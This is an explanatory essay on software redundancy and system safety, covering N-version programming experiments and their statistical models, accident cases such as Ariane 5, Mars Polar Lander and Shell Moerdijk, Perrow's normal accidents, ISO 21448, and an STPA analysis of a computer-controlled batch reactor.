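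The complaint about quality is weak. The average version in the criticised experiment failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, although his inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The claim of different results has a more basic problem. In the UCLA study that the critics relied on most, only two of the 82 faults in six versions before acceptance were identical. But a voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often versions fail on the same input, which they can do even when their faults are very different. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the study had tested for this. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification, which prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, left less room for diversity than their own six-page one.

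A later experiment is the best evidence on whether a stricter process would have helped. NASA and four universities produced twenty versions of another program, using a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to the one at UCLA. Kelly himself took part. The versions again failed together too often for their failures to be independent. Groups of three were again much more reliable than single versions, with an average failure rate of 0.02 per cent compared with 0.6 per cent. The report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, draws the same contrast with hardware, where physical wear can make failures independent.

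Joseph raised a more reasonable objection than the critics' others. He argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that stops giving answers can't count as reliable. The difference between safety and reliability also matters here. On the Swedish railway, a detected disagreement stops the trains, so the system fails safely. But an aircraft that needs its flight computer to stay in the air has no safe way to stop mid-flight.

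Neither side showed that N-version programming was worthless or that it could deliver extreme reliability. Knight and Leveson had said in 1986 that their result came from one problem and might not extend to others. They had also said that more versions might still achieve the required reliability if the calculation allowed for shared failures. Both their experiment and the other side's university experiments used students working on small tasks.

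### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation that doesn't depend on the teams communicating or having common training. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on input x. θ is near zero for easy inputs and high for inputs that many programmers would mishandle.

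Suppose two teams work so separately that their programs amount to two random draws from this population. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use, with E for the average, gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

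The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause a version to fail with probability 0.1, and the rest never do. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. If two versions failed independently, both would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. When the first version fails, the input must be one of the difficult 1 per cent, so the second version fails on it with probability 0.1 rather than 0.001.

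The pair in this example fails only if both versions fail. This arrangement suits a reactor protection system in which either computer can order a shutdown, though it causes some unnecessary shutdowns. Three versions that decide by majority fail when any two of them fail. Here that happens with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the three versions are more likely to fail than the pair, but they can outvote a version that raises a false alarm.

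More versions usually help, but by less than engineers had hoped. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each version fails with an average probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the designers want a system that fails less than once in a billion inputs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee's model requires seventeen. More versions can even make the result worse when most programs get an input wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent.

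The model explains the Knight–Leveson result better than it predicts the reliability of a new system. To measure θ for even one input, an engineer would need many independently written programs. The model also gives averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, but a customer receives one pair, which may have no failures in common or may fail on exactly the same inputs.

### Making the versions differ on purpose

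The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both teams draw from the same population of programs. A project could instead require them to use different programming languages, algorithms or test methods, so that different inputs would be difficult for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If method A has the difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, then

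P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if versions written by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so versions written by different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of inputs were difficult for both versions. Now each method has its own difficult 1 per cent. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of the inputs that are difficult for A are also difficult for B, both versions fail with probability 10⁻⁵. This is a tenth of the probability for two versions written by the same method, but ten times the probability if failures were independent. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1 per cent, so the overlap has to be smaller than that to beat independence. The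 methods must therefore not only differ but also compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Writing a backup in a different programming language seems unlikely to stop it from sharing a mistake about geometry. Backups that do the job in different ways are more promising, such as aircraft instruments that estimate speed from different physical principles. Even these share any mistakes engineers made in deciding what the whole system should do.

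Deliberate diversity can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus required different methods for the flight control programs of its A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues report, keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch these errors. Both aircraft used more than one type of processor.

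### Ariane 5 and the NASA flight tests

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its motion and orientation. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, which came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the software grew too large for the space set aside for it. This shut down the standby unit and, within a tenth of a second, the active one. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket broke apart.

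The spare unit could have helped if a circuit had burned out, but not against an assumption built into both units. Leveson counts overconfidence in redundancy among the important factors in the loss, while Lyu, in *Software Reliability Engineering* (2007), treats the loss as a classic case of software reused without proper certification. The explanations are compatible, since reuse brought in the fault and duplication gave false reassurance about it. N-version programming might not have saved the rocket either, because a second team working from the same Ariane 4 flight data could reasonably have allowed the same space for the number. Leveson classifies the accident as one in which the components met their specified requirements, so β, which is a fraction of component failures, does not cover it.

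Redundancy can also introduce new faults. It requires a part that compares the copies, chooses which to use and switches between them, and this part can be more complicated than what it protects. Leveson cites a 1988 report by Mackall on flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its computerised control system. All the software problems in those tests came from the redundancy management system, which engineers had added to protect against software errors, and none came from the much simpler control software.

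This result shows that failure of the manager belongs in the fault tree, often as an event that can cause the top event by itself. But it comes from one aircraft, and it doesn't show that the aircraft would have been safer with a single version over thousands of flights, during which a rare fault in the control software might have appeared.

### When a backup is worth having

The cooling system shows roughly how reliable the manager has to be. Adding a second pump reduces the chance of losing cooling from 10⁻² to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, a gain of roughly 9 × 10⁻³. Switching equipment that disabled both pumps once in 1,000 demands would cancel only a ninth of that gain, so the second pump would still be well worth having. A third pump reduces the chance by only another 8 × 10⁻⁵. If the extra valves and logic disabled all the pumps even once in 10,000 demands, the plant would be more likely to lose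 cooling with three pumps than with two.

Redundancy improves reliability most when the copies fail mainly from separate physical causes (a low β) and the switching or voting is simple. Each further copy helps less. Redundancy adds risk when the copies share the fault most likely to occur, or when the equipment that manages them fails more often than the backup helps. The benefit also shrinks if people test less because they have a backup, as some advocates of N-version programming proposed.

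Software redundancy should be compared with other uses of the same money. Littlewood and colleagues describe an industrial experiment with a *recovery block*, in which a second program takes over if the first one's output fails a check. It masked about 70 per cent of the failures that the first program would have caused alone. Whether that justifies the cost depends on what additional testing would have achieved, and testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap programs from large language models have prompted people to experiment with many versions again. But AI models can share errors too, and cheaper programs don't make the difficult inputs any easier to handle.

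No practical amount of testing can show that a system meets an extreme reliability target. Civil aviation rules are usually taken to require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that software versions fail independently at such levels, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. By 2001, there were no reported catastrophes due to software design faults in aircraft and railway systems that used diverse software. This record is mildly encouraging, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion hours from a rate ten times higher.

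## Accidents in which no component failed

Ariane 5 broke apart even though, by Leveson's account, all its components met their specified requirements. If such accidents are a distinct class with their own causes, engineers need ways of looking for them that don't start from a list of component failures. But they may seem distinct only because "failure" is defined too narrowly to include what went wrong.

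### Why reliable parts are not enough

The argument has three premises:

1. A component is reliable to the extent that it does what its specification requires.
2. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a reactor producing more heat than its cooling can remove.
3. Components can each do what their specifications require and together put the system into such a state.

It follows that a system can be dangerous even if all its components are perfectly reliable.

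The first premise is a definition. The second is less mysterious than it may sound. Leveson calls emergent properties such as safety "irreducible", but *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, an essay on her work, points out that she still explains them by how the parts interact.

The third premise is a claim about the world, and the argument depends on it. Let C be the event that every component meets its specification on a given day, and H the event that the system enters a hazardous state. Then

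P(H) = P(H | C) P(C) + P(H | not C) P(not C)

Suppose all the components conform on 99 per cent of days. A hazard arises on one in ten of the other days, and on one in a thousand of the days when everything conforms. The overall probability of a hazard is then about 2 × 10⁻³ per day. If better components make non-conforming days ten times rarer, it drops to 1.1 × 10⁻³. Perfect components would still leave 10⁻³, because they don't change P(H | C), the probability of a hazard when every component conforms.

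Reliability is therefore enough only where P(H | C) is negligible, as it may be for a domestic boiler.

A system can also be safe when some of its components are unreliable. In a typical lift, springs clamp the brake shut unless an electromagnet holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. A lift with an unreliable electricity supply would often strand people between floors, but it wouldn't drop them. The brake must still grip, however. Safety always depends on the reliability of some parts, and the design determines which ones.

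Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank will probably last longer, but if it bursts, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage. An operator who ignores a procedure that doesn't fit the circumstances is less reliable, if reliability means following procedures, but may prevent an accident.

### The computer-controlled reactor

In 1982 the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a batch reactor in England, which Leveson retells. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The accident then happened in five steps:

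1. The computer added catalyst, and the reaction began to give off heat.
2. It started to increase the flow of cooling water.
3. A signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and held every control where it was, which kept the water flow low.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson's claim that no component failed may be slightly too strong, since low oil suggests a leak, poor maintenance or a faulty gauge. But the oil had nothing to do with the heat. Any alarm at that moment would have had the same effect, and the computer, the water valve and the relief valve all worked as their designers intended.

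The instruction was also reasonable for most of the batch, because it gave people time to investigate before anything changed. It was dangerous only after the catalyst had been added and before enough cooling water was flowing. Suppose this period lasts ten minutes in an eight-hour batch, the plant runs continuously, and alarms occur at random about once a month. Each alarm then has a 2 per cent chance of falling within the dangerous period, so the reactor will overheat about once every four years. A more reliable computer would make no difference. Fewer alarms would help, but changing the instruction would be better because it would remove the danger.

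The instruction could have been safer. "Keep things as they are" might mean holding the valves still or holding the temperature steady. Before the catalyst goes in, the two are much the same. Afterwards, the computer can hold the temperature steady only by continuing to open the water valve.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. A Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The lander had sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one.

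Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. It was supposed to act on this information only below 40 metres.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two positive readings, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a length d between these limits, the result depended on when the signal began relative to the readings. If the timing was random, the chance was

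P(two positive readings) = (d − 10) / 10

or 60 per cent for a signal of 16 milliseconds. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice under Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or longer.

Once the software had recorded a touchdown, it kept the record. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position, but the false signals had stopped by then, so the sensors passed. The software then combined this result with the old touchdown record and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. One line of code to clear the old record would have prevented this, and the engineers on the next lander added one.

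Leveson treats the loss as one in which the components met their specified requirements, though the case is less clear-cut than the reactor. The leg sensors did meet theirs, since engineers knew about the false signals and considered them normal. The software met the detailed software requirements but arguably not the system requirements, which forbade any use of the sensor data above the set altitude. Whoever wrote the software requirements left that rule out. JPL says that the software "did not behave in the manner intended", and SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE* also blames poor implementation.

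It is also a poor argument against fault trees. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists drew one for the descent and identified the danger of a premature touchdown signal. They dropped the matter because they had the wrong information about the design and were reassured by the contractor's description of the software and its testing.

The people who knew about the false signals had apparently not talked to those who knew about the stored record. Engineers saw the false signals in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, other engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the specialist responsible for the sensors. Even the decision to start reading the sensors early had a good reason: it kept the processor load steady, and uneven load had been a problem on earlier missions.

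A full test of the legs and software together might have exposed the fault. The team ran one in June 1998, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. After correcting the wiring, the engineers pressed on the footpads to check the sensors but did not unfold the legs again.

### The explosions at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, two explosions destroyed part of a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosions MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk*, they injured two employees and threw debris 800 metres. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* explains that the unit used hydrogen and a catalyst to turn a by-product into a useful chemical. Liquid ethylbenzene flowing over the catalyst carried away the heat from the reaction.

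Staff had just replaced the catalyst and were flushing the reactor with warm ethylbenzene before restarting it, as they had done many times. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, traces their confidence to a 1977 test that found the procedure safe at 130 °C with the catalyst then in use. Shell had since modified the plant and adopted an improved catalyst, which reacted with ethylbenzene. One of Shell's safety engineers told a meeting, reported by KIVI, that the company had not tested for such a reaction because it considered the liquid inert.

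Some of the catalyst remained too dry for the liquid to carry the heat away. The reaction sped up, gas formed, and the pressure rose. The automatic protection system then tripped. It closed the pipes leading to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of them, but this also trapped the gas. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, which follows the Safety Board's findings, includes this step in the sequence. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices to control, and the reactor burst.

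The designers had protected the flare against liquid on the assumption that the reactor would not be producing gas uncontrollably at the same time. A second protection system of the same design would also have closed the gas's escape route, and a more reliable system would have been more likely to trap the gas.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson notes that the designers deliberately included features in the control software that made the reaction harder for the operators to manage. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers recommends that control systems be stable during start-up as well as in normal running.

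A Dutch court nevertheless fined Shell €2.5 million for the explosion, ruling that the company had not taken sufficient measures to prevent such an accident (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019). If the company counts as a component and the law as its specification, a component did fail. Moerdijk therefore supports the third premise well for equipment, but not for the organisation that ran it.

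### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* offers a general explanation of why some technologies are prone to surprises like these. He classified systems along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is high when parts affect one another in ways operators don't expect and can't easily see, for example because one part serves several purposes or because the instruments show conditions only indirectly. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack. Steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, and operators can't pause the process or find a substitute for something that has gone wrong.

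| | Mostly simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

The Kletz reactor belongs in the top right of Perrow's chart, among systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. The gearbox oil and the cooling water affected each other only through the computer, which an operator could easily overlook, and the heat of the reaction left little time to discover the connection. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but people have time to correct them, for example by moving a lecture when two departments book the same hall.

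Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires central control and drilled responses. He thought that no organisation could do both well, and that extra safety devices often increased the danger by adding connections. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

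Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, cites Perrow for the view that accidents develop through a combination of several small failures, both mechanical and human. Leveson's account differs in that it also includes accidents with no failures.

In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. This accident, one of Qureshi's cases, is borderline because the equipment for telling friend from foe malfunctioned. No other technical malfunction contributed, and Qureshi attributes the accident mainly to the organisation and to how people used the technology.

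"Inevitable" is ambiguous here. If 400 plants each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 25 years. Given long enough, an accident becomes almost certain in any technology whose risk isn't zero, including dams. To say something distinctive, Perrow has to show that engineers and managers can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling.

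Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, argued that some organisations combine central control with local judgement. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, crews launch and land aircraft within minutes of each other on a crowded deck, with very few serious accidents for such dangerous work. The researchers found a strict hierarchy in routine operations, but when the pace increased, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing.

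This is good evidence that the combination is possible, but weaker evidence that other organisations could copy it, because the researchers chose places that already had good records. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times and can learn how things interact, whereas Mars Polar Lander had one attempt at landing. A good record may also be partly luck. When the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which also had an apparently excellent record, he found a long series of near misses and mostly agreed with Perrow.

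Reliable conduct isn't always safe, either. The operators at Three Mile Island made matters worse partly by following their training. Supporters of the Berkeley research can answer that "high reliability", as they use the term, includes knowing when to depart from routine.

A more damaging criticism is that nobody knows how to measure Perrow's two dimensions. Perrow admitted that he placed systems on his chart by subjective judgement. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to decide after an accident that the system was complex and tightly coupled. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this criticism and also disputed Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at another American reactor, Davis-Besse, and operators made a similar mistake, but the warning did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island in time. On this view, the accident there two years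 later was due more to poor communication than to unavoidable complexity.

Perrow's dimensions are still useful for comparing designs. An engineer can ask whether a change would add a hidden connection or leave less time to respond, without having to quantify either. But the dimensions don't justify his confidence about which industries to close.

### Is a wrong specification itself a failure?

Many engineers would say that the specification failed in all three cases. Someone gave the programmers a bad instruction, someone left out a sentence about the sensors, and someone assumed that a liquid was inert. If people count as components, as they do in much of safety engineering, then a component failed each time, and the difference between component failure and component interaction is only a matter of words.

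IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recognises "systematic failures", which have a definite cause in the design or the way people produced it. Its examples include mistakes in the safety requirements. Engineers who follow the standard would therefore call what happened at Kletz's reactor a systematic failure, and they already have a duty to prevent such failures.

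Leveson weakens her case by saying that software does not "fail" unless the computer hardware does. If failure means departing from requirements, a program fails whenever a coding error makes it give a wrong answer. Her more careful claim is that most losses involving software now come from mistakes in the requirements. All three cases fit that claim at least in part, but three well-known accidents can't establish what causes most such losses.

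The choice of words does make a practical difference, because it affects what engineers look for before an accident:

| Case | Looking for a failed component | Looking for a dangerous interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch reactor | Does the computer hold the controls when an alarm sounds? | What happens if the controls freeze at each stage of a batch? |
| Mars Polar Lander | Does each sensor detect the ground? | What else can trigger a sensor, and how long does the software keep the result? |
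| Shell Moerdijk | Does the protection system close the outlet when it should? | What if the reactor is producing gas when the outlet closes? |

Most answers to the questions in the middle column were falsely reassuring. An FMEA of the reactor's computer would list failure modes such as "no output" or "wrong output". It would probably not list "holds the water flow steady after an alarm", because the computer was designed to do that. Testing the computer against its specification would confirm that it did this every time.

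Calling the specification a failure after an accident is accurate enough in ordinary speech, but it doesn't help engineers find the mistake in advance. They can estimate a component's failure rate and test the component against its specification. To find out whether the specification itself is wrong, they have to compare it with something else, such as the hazards of the whole plant. The word "failed" can also end an inquiry too soon. In her analysis of Moerdijk, Leveson complains that the word assigns blame to a person or a program without explaining why they did something dangerous.

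Older methods can also represent interactions. Once an engineer has thought of the reactor's problem, a fault tree can represent it as "computer freezes the water flow" AND "catalyst recently added". Chemical engineers also have a long-established method, the hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a plant asking what would happen if there were more, less or none of each flow. A team studying a reactor would obviously consider "less cooling water", though it might not think of a gearbox alarm as a cause. The objection that a broad enough idea of failure can include all these accidents is therefore right, but in practice engineers who hold that idea still need a separate search for interactions.

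### How the car industry deals with hazards without a malfunction

The car industry has a separate standard for finding and dealing with hazards that can occur when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Hazards caused by malfunctions are covered by ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

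The standard attributes these hazards to *functional insufficiencies*. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody considered a vehicle lying on its side, or a part's performance may be too limited for the situation, as when low sun dazzles a camera that meets its data sheet. An insufficiency causes a hazard only when the car encounters a *triggering condition*, such as the overturned vehicle or the low sun. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as drivers trusting the system too much.

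Engineers analysing radar-based automatic emergency braking first define what the function should do and how it could cause harm, such as by braking hard on an open motorway so that the car is hit from behind. They then look for conditions that could trigger this. A steel bridge beyond a dip in the road, for instance, may return an echo like that of a stationary lorry. If the car brakes in response, the radar has still measured the echo correctly and the brakes have carried out a valid command.

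One remedy is to require a camera to confirm the obstacle before the car brakes hard. That would reduce false braking at bridges, but the car might fail to brake for a real lorry in fog. Engineers have to judge the two risks together, which they cannot do by examining the radar or the camera alone.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The bridge starts as an unknown hazardous scenario. Once the engineers know about it, they can change the design and test the result until the remaining risk is acceptable. Showing that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered is harder. Manufacturers look for them through analysis, simulation and driving on varied roads.

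To show by test driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that false braking happens less than once in 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without a single case. Even then, the result would apply only to similar roads, weather and traffic, and a major software update could put it in doubt. The standard therefore also requires manufacturers to watch for new hazards once the cars are on the road.

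## Treating safety as a control problem

A fault tree can include a dangerous interaction only after an engineer has thought of it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), gives engineers a way to find such interactions. They look for missing or ineffective control instead of starting from a list of failures.

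### Constraints, controllers and process models

STAMP starts from the *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. One of Leveson's examples is that the power must never be on while an access door is open. A machine might break this constraint because a switch has failed, because a technician has bypassed the switch to save time, or because nobody told the designer that the door would ever open. In each case the investigator asks what should have enforced the constraint and why it didn't.

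Older machines enforced many constraints through their physical design. A mechanical linkage can move in only a few ways, while a program can send almost any command at any moment. Remote control also took information away from operators. A train driver who saw a gauge needle flicker knew that the engine valves were responding and that the gauge was connected. In a control room, operators see only what the designers chose to display. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light for the relief valve showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

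A controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out the state of the process, according to a list that Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A thermostat has a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a simple rule relating heating to temperature, and a thermometer. Its *process model* contains one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's contains a great many. A computer holds its process model in the program's variables, and a person holds it as a mental picture.

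Controllers choose commands according to their process models, so a controller with a wrong model can give a harmful command when nothing is broken. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, via a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer. But in the computer's database R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and selecting Rozo required typing its full name. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. The display also omitted waypoints behind the aircraft, which made it harder for the crew to realise they had already passed the one they were looking for.

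A process model may be wrong from the start because of poor training or mistaken software requirements. It can also become wrong when feedback is missing, misleading or late. If a reactor warms by 4 °C a minute and the readings arrive two minutes late, the temperature in the controller's model is 8 °C too low even though the thermometer is accurate.

The operators at Shell Moerdijk had a wrong model of this kind. In Leveson's account, they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and increased the heat, which would have been reasonable if their model had been correct. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising and too few sensors to detect the hotspots, and they regarded the alarms and pressure fluctuations as normal for a start-up.

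Two controllers can also have incompatible models of who is doing what. Before the American jets shot down the helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the officer responsible for tracking aircraft thought her duties stopped at the 36th parallel. The controller for the area north of that line thought she was tracking aircraft there too. Leveson cites Jacques Leplat's research in the steel industry, which found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where people's activities overlapped, even though those areas accounted for only a small part of the work.

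### From the regulator to the machine

The same kind of control loop exists at higher levels. Legislatures pass laws, regulators turn them into rules and certificates, company managers set policy and budgets, and supervisors instruct the people who run the machines. Each level constrains the one below it and relies on reports from it. Leveson draws two such hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it, with information passing between them.

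Pacemakers show why that exchange matters. Designers originally assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors began implanting pacemakers in children, the hazard analysis needed to be revised, even if the device stayed the same.

Moerdijk had weaknesses at several levels. The operators wrote the start-up instructions without enough experience, and no safety specialist reviewed them. Managers assigned people who lacked the qualifications stated in the site's own safety report. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents, though without an explosion, at other Shell installations, yet the analysts at Moerdijk assumed that it could not react with ethylbenzene. Government inspectors were short of resources and mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks.

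STAMP also discourages investigators from settling on one convenient cause. For the Cali crash, Leveson lists seven explanations of why the pilot's request for the Rozo approach led to a turn towards Romeo. They include a hurried crew, a chart that disagreed with the database, inadequate airline training and the absence of an international standard for such databases. Each would explain the turn, so the choice of just one may reflect the investigator more than the crash. A STAMP analysis includes all seven, each at the level where it arose.

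STAMP's breadth is also a weakness, because it describes every accident as inadequate control and so no accident could count as evidence against it. A definition of failure that covers every accident has the same drawback. In the mailing-list message *Sorry about message just sent*, Leveson (2013) quotes a critic who objected to redefining causation when the existing concept had served science for centuries. STAMP arguably needs no new concept, since a control flaw is a cause in the ordinary sense if the accident would not have happened without it. The model's practical value depends on whether it leads engineers to dangers they would otherwise miss.

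### STPA on the batch reactor

STPA turns the model into a procedure. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) tried an early version on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and on Ontario's public water supply. STPA now has four steps, which are easiest to follow using Kletz's batch reactor as an example. In that case, the computer held the cooling water at a low flow after an unrelated alarm. The example below assumes some details of the plant.

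The analysts begin by agreeing with the owners and other interested parties on the losses to prevent. Here these are injury or death (L1), pollution (L2), and damage to the plant (L3). They then state the hazards that could lead to them:

- H1: The reaction produces heat faster than the condenser removes it (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: The contents of the reactor escape into the open air (L1, L2).

Neither hazard's definition refers to a broken component. Inverting H1 gives the safety constraint that the cooling must always be able to remove the heat of the reaction.

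The second step is to draw the control structure. In words, from top to bottom, it looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plant managers | Production targets; policy on alarms | Production and incident reports |
| Engineers and programmers | The computer's program | Test results; reports of problems |
| Operators | Start or stop a batch; adjust valves by hand | Displays and alarms |
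| Computer | Open or close the catalyst valve; increase or reduce cooling water | Temperatures, flows and fault signals |

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it could be unsafe. STPA uses four types of *unsafe control action*. For "increase cooling water" they might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action by the computer |
|---|---|
| Not given | Does not increase the flow when catalyst is in the reactor and the reaction is producing heat |
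| Given wrongly | Increases the flow when the batch is already too cold, so that the reaction stalls and unreacted material builds up, which may later react all at once |
| Mistimed | Starts to increase the flow only after the reaction has begun to produce more heat than the existing flow can remove |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Stops increasing the flow before it matches the heat of the reaction; or continues for so long that another reactor on the same supply runs short of water |

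The accident appears in this table as an increase that stopped too soon, and an analyst could write that entry without foreseeing trouble with a gearbox.

The gearbox comes in at the fourth step, when the analysts write causal scenarios. They ask why the computer might give an unsafe command, and why a correct command might have no effect. For an increase that stops too soon, the scenarios could include these:

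- A fault signal arrives from elsewhere in the plant, and the program holds every control where it is, as its requirements specify.
- The program records the flow as adequate because it has sent the command to open the valve, and there is no flow meter to check it.
- An operator goes to look at the gearbox, assuming that the computer is still regulating the temperature.
- The water valve sticks half open.

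The fault signal caused the accident. The sticking valve is an ordinary component failure, which an FMEA would also list. The operator was mistaken about the computer, not the reactor, and a clearer alarm message might prevent that mistake. The analysts can also continue up the control structure and ask, for instance, whether the people who wrote the alarm rule knew how quickly the reaction heats up.

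The last task is to turn the scenarios into requirements. Leveson derives the rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The order is right, but taken literally the rule may be too weak, because some water was already flowing when the alarm froze the controls. A stricter version would be:

- R1: The computer must not open the catalyst valve until a flow meter shows enough cooling water for the greatest heat the batch can produce.

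Under R1 the alarm would have held the water at a safe flow, and the reactor would not have overheated.

R1 doesn't make freezing the controls safe in general, though. If an alarm arrives while catalyst is still going in, holding every control means leaving the catalyst valve open, and the batch may receive more catalyst than the cooling can handle. Analysts would find this by going through the same four types for "add catalyst", where it is a command applied too long. It calls for another requirement:

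- R2: After any alarm, the computer must close the catalyst valve and continue to regulate the temperature.

R1 also has a drawback, because full cooling from the start could chill the batch and let unreacted material build up, which the table lists as a danger. The chemists might prefer to add the catalyst in small doses and increase the cooling as they do. STPA can reveal this conflict, but resolving it takes knowledge of the reaction.

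### What a fault tree of the same plant would show

A fault tree for "reactor overheats" would have branches for a failed water pump, a sticking valve, a faulty temperature sensor and a loss of power. It would show which of these could cause overheating alone and which only in combination. It might also have a box labelled "software fails", though Leveson calls such boxes useless and misleading.

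The tree could have included the accident if the analysis had gone one step past the "software fails" box. An analyst who asked why the flow was low, and then why the computer had not increased it, could have found the rule about alarms.

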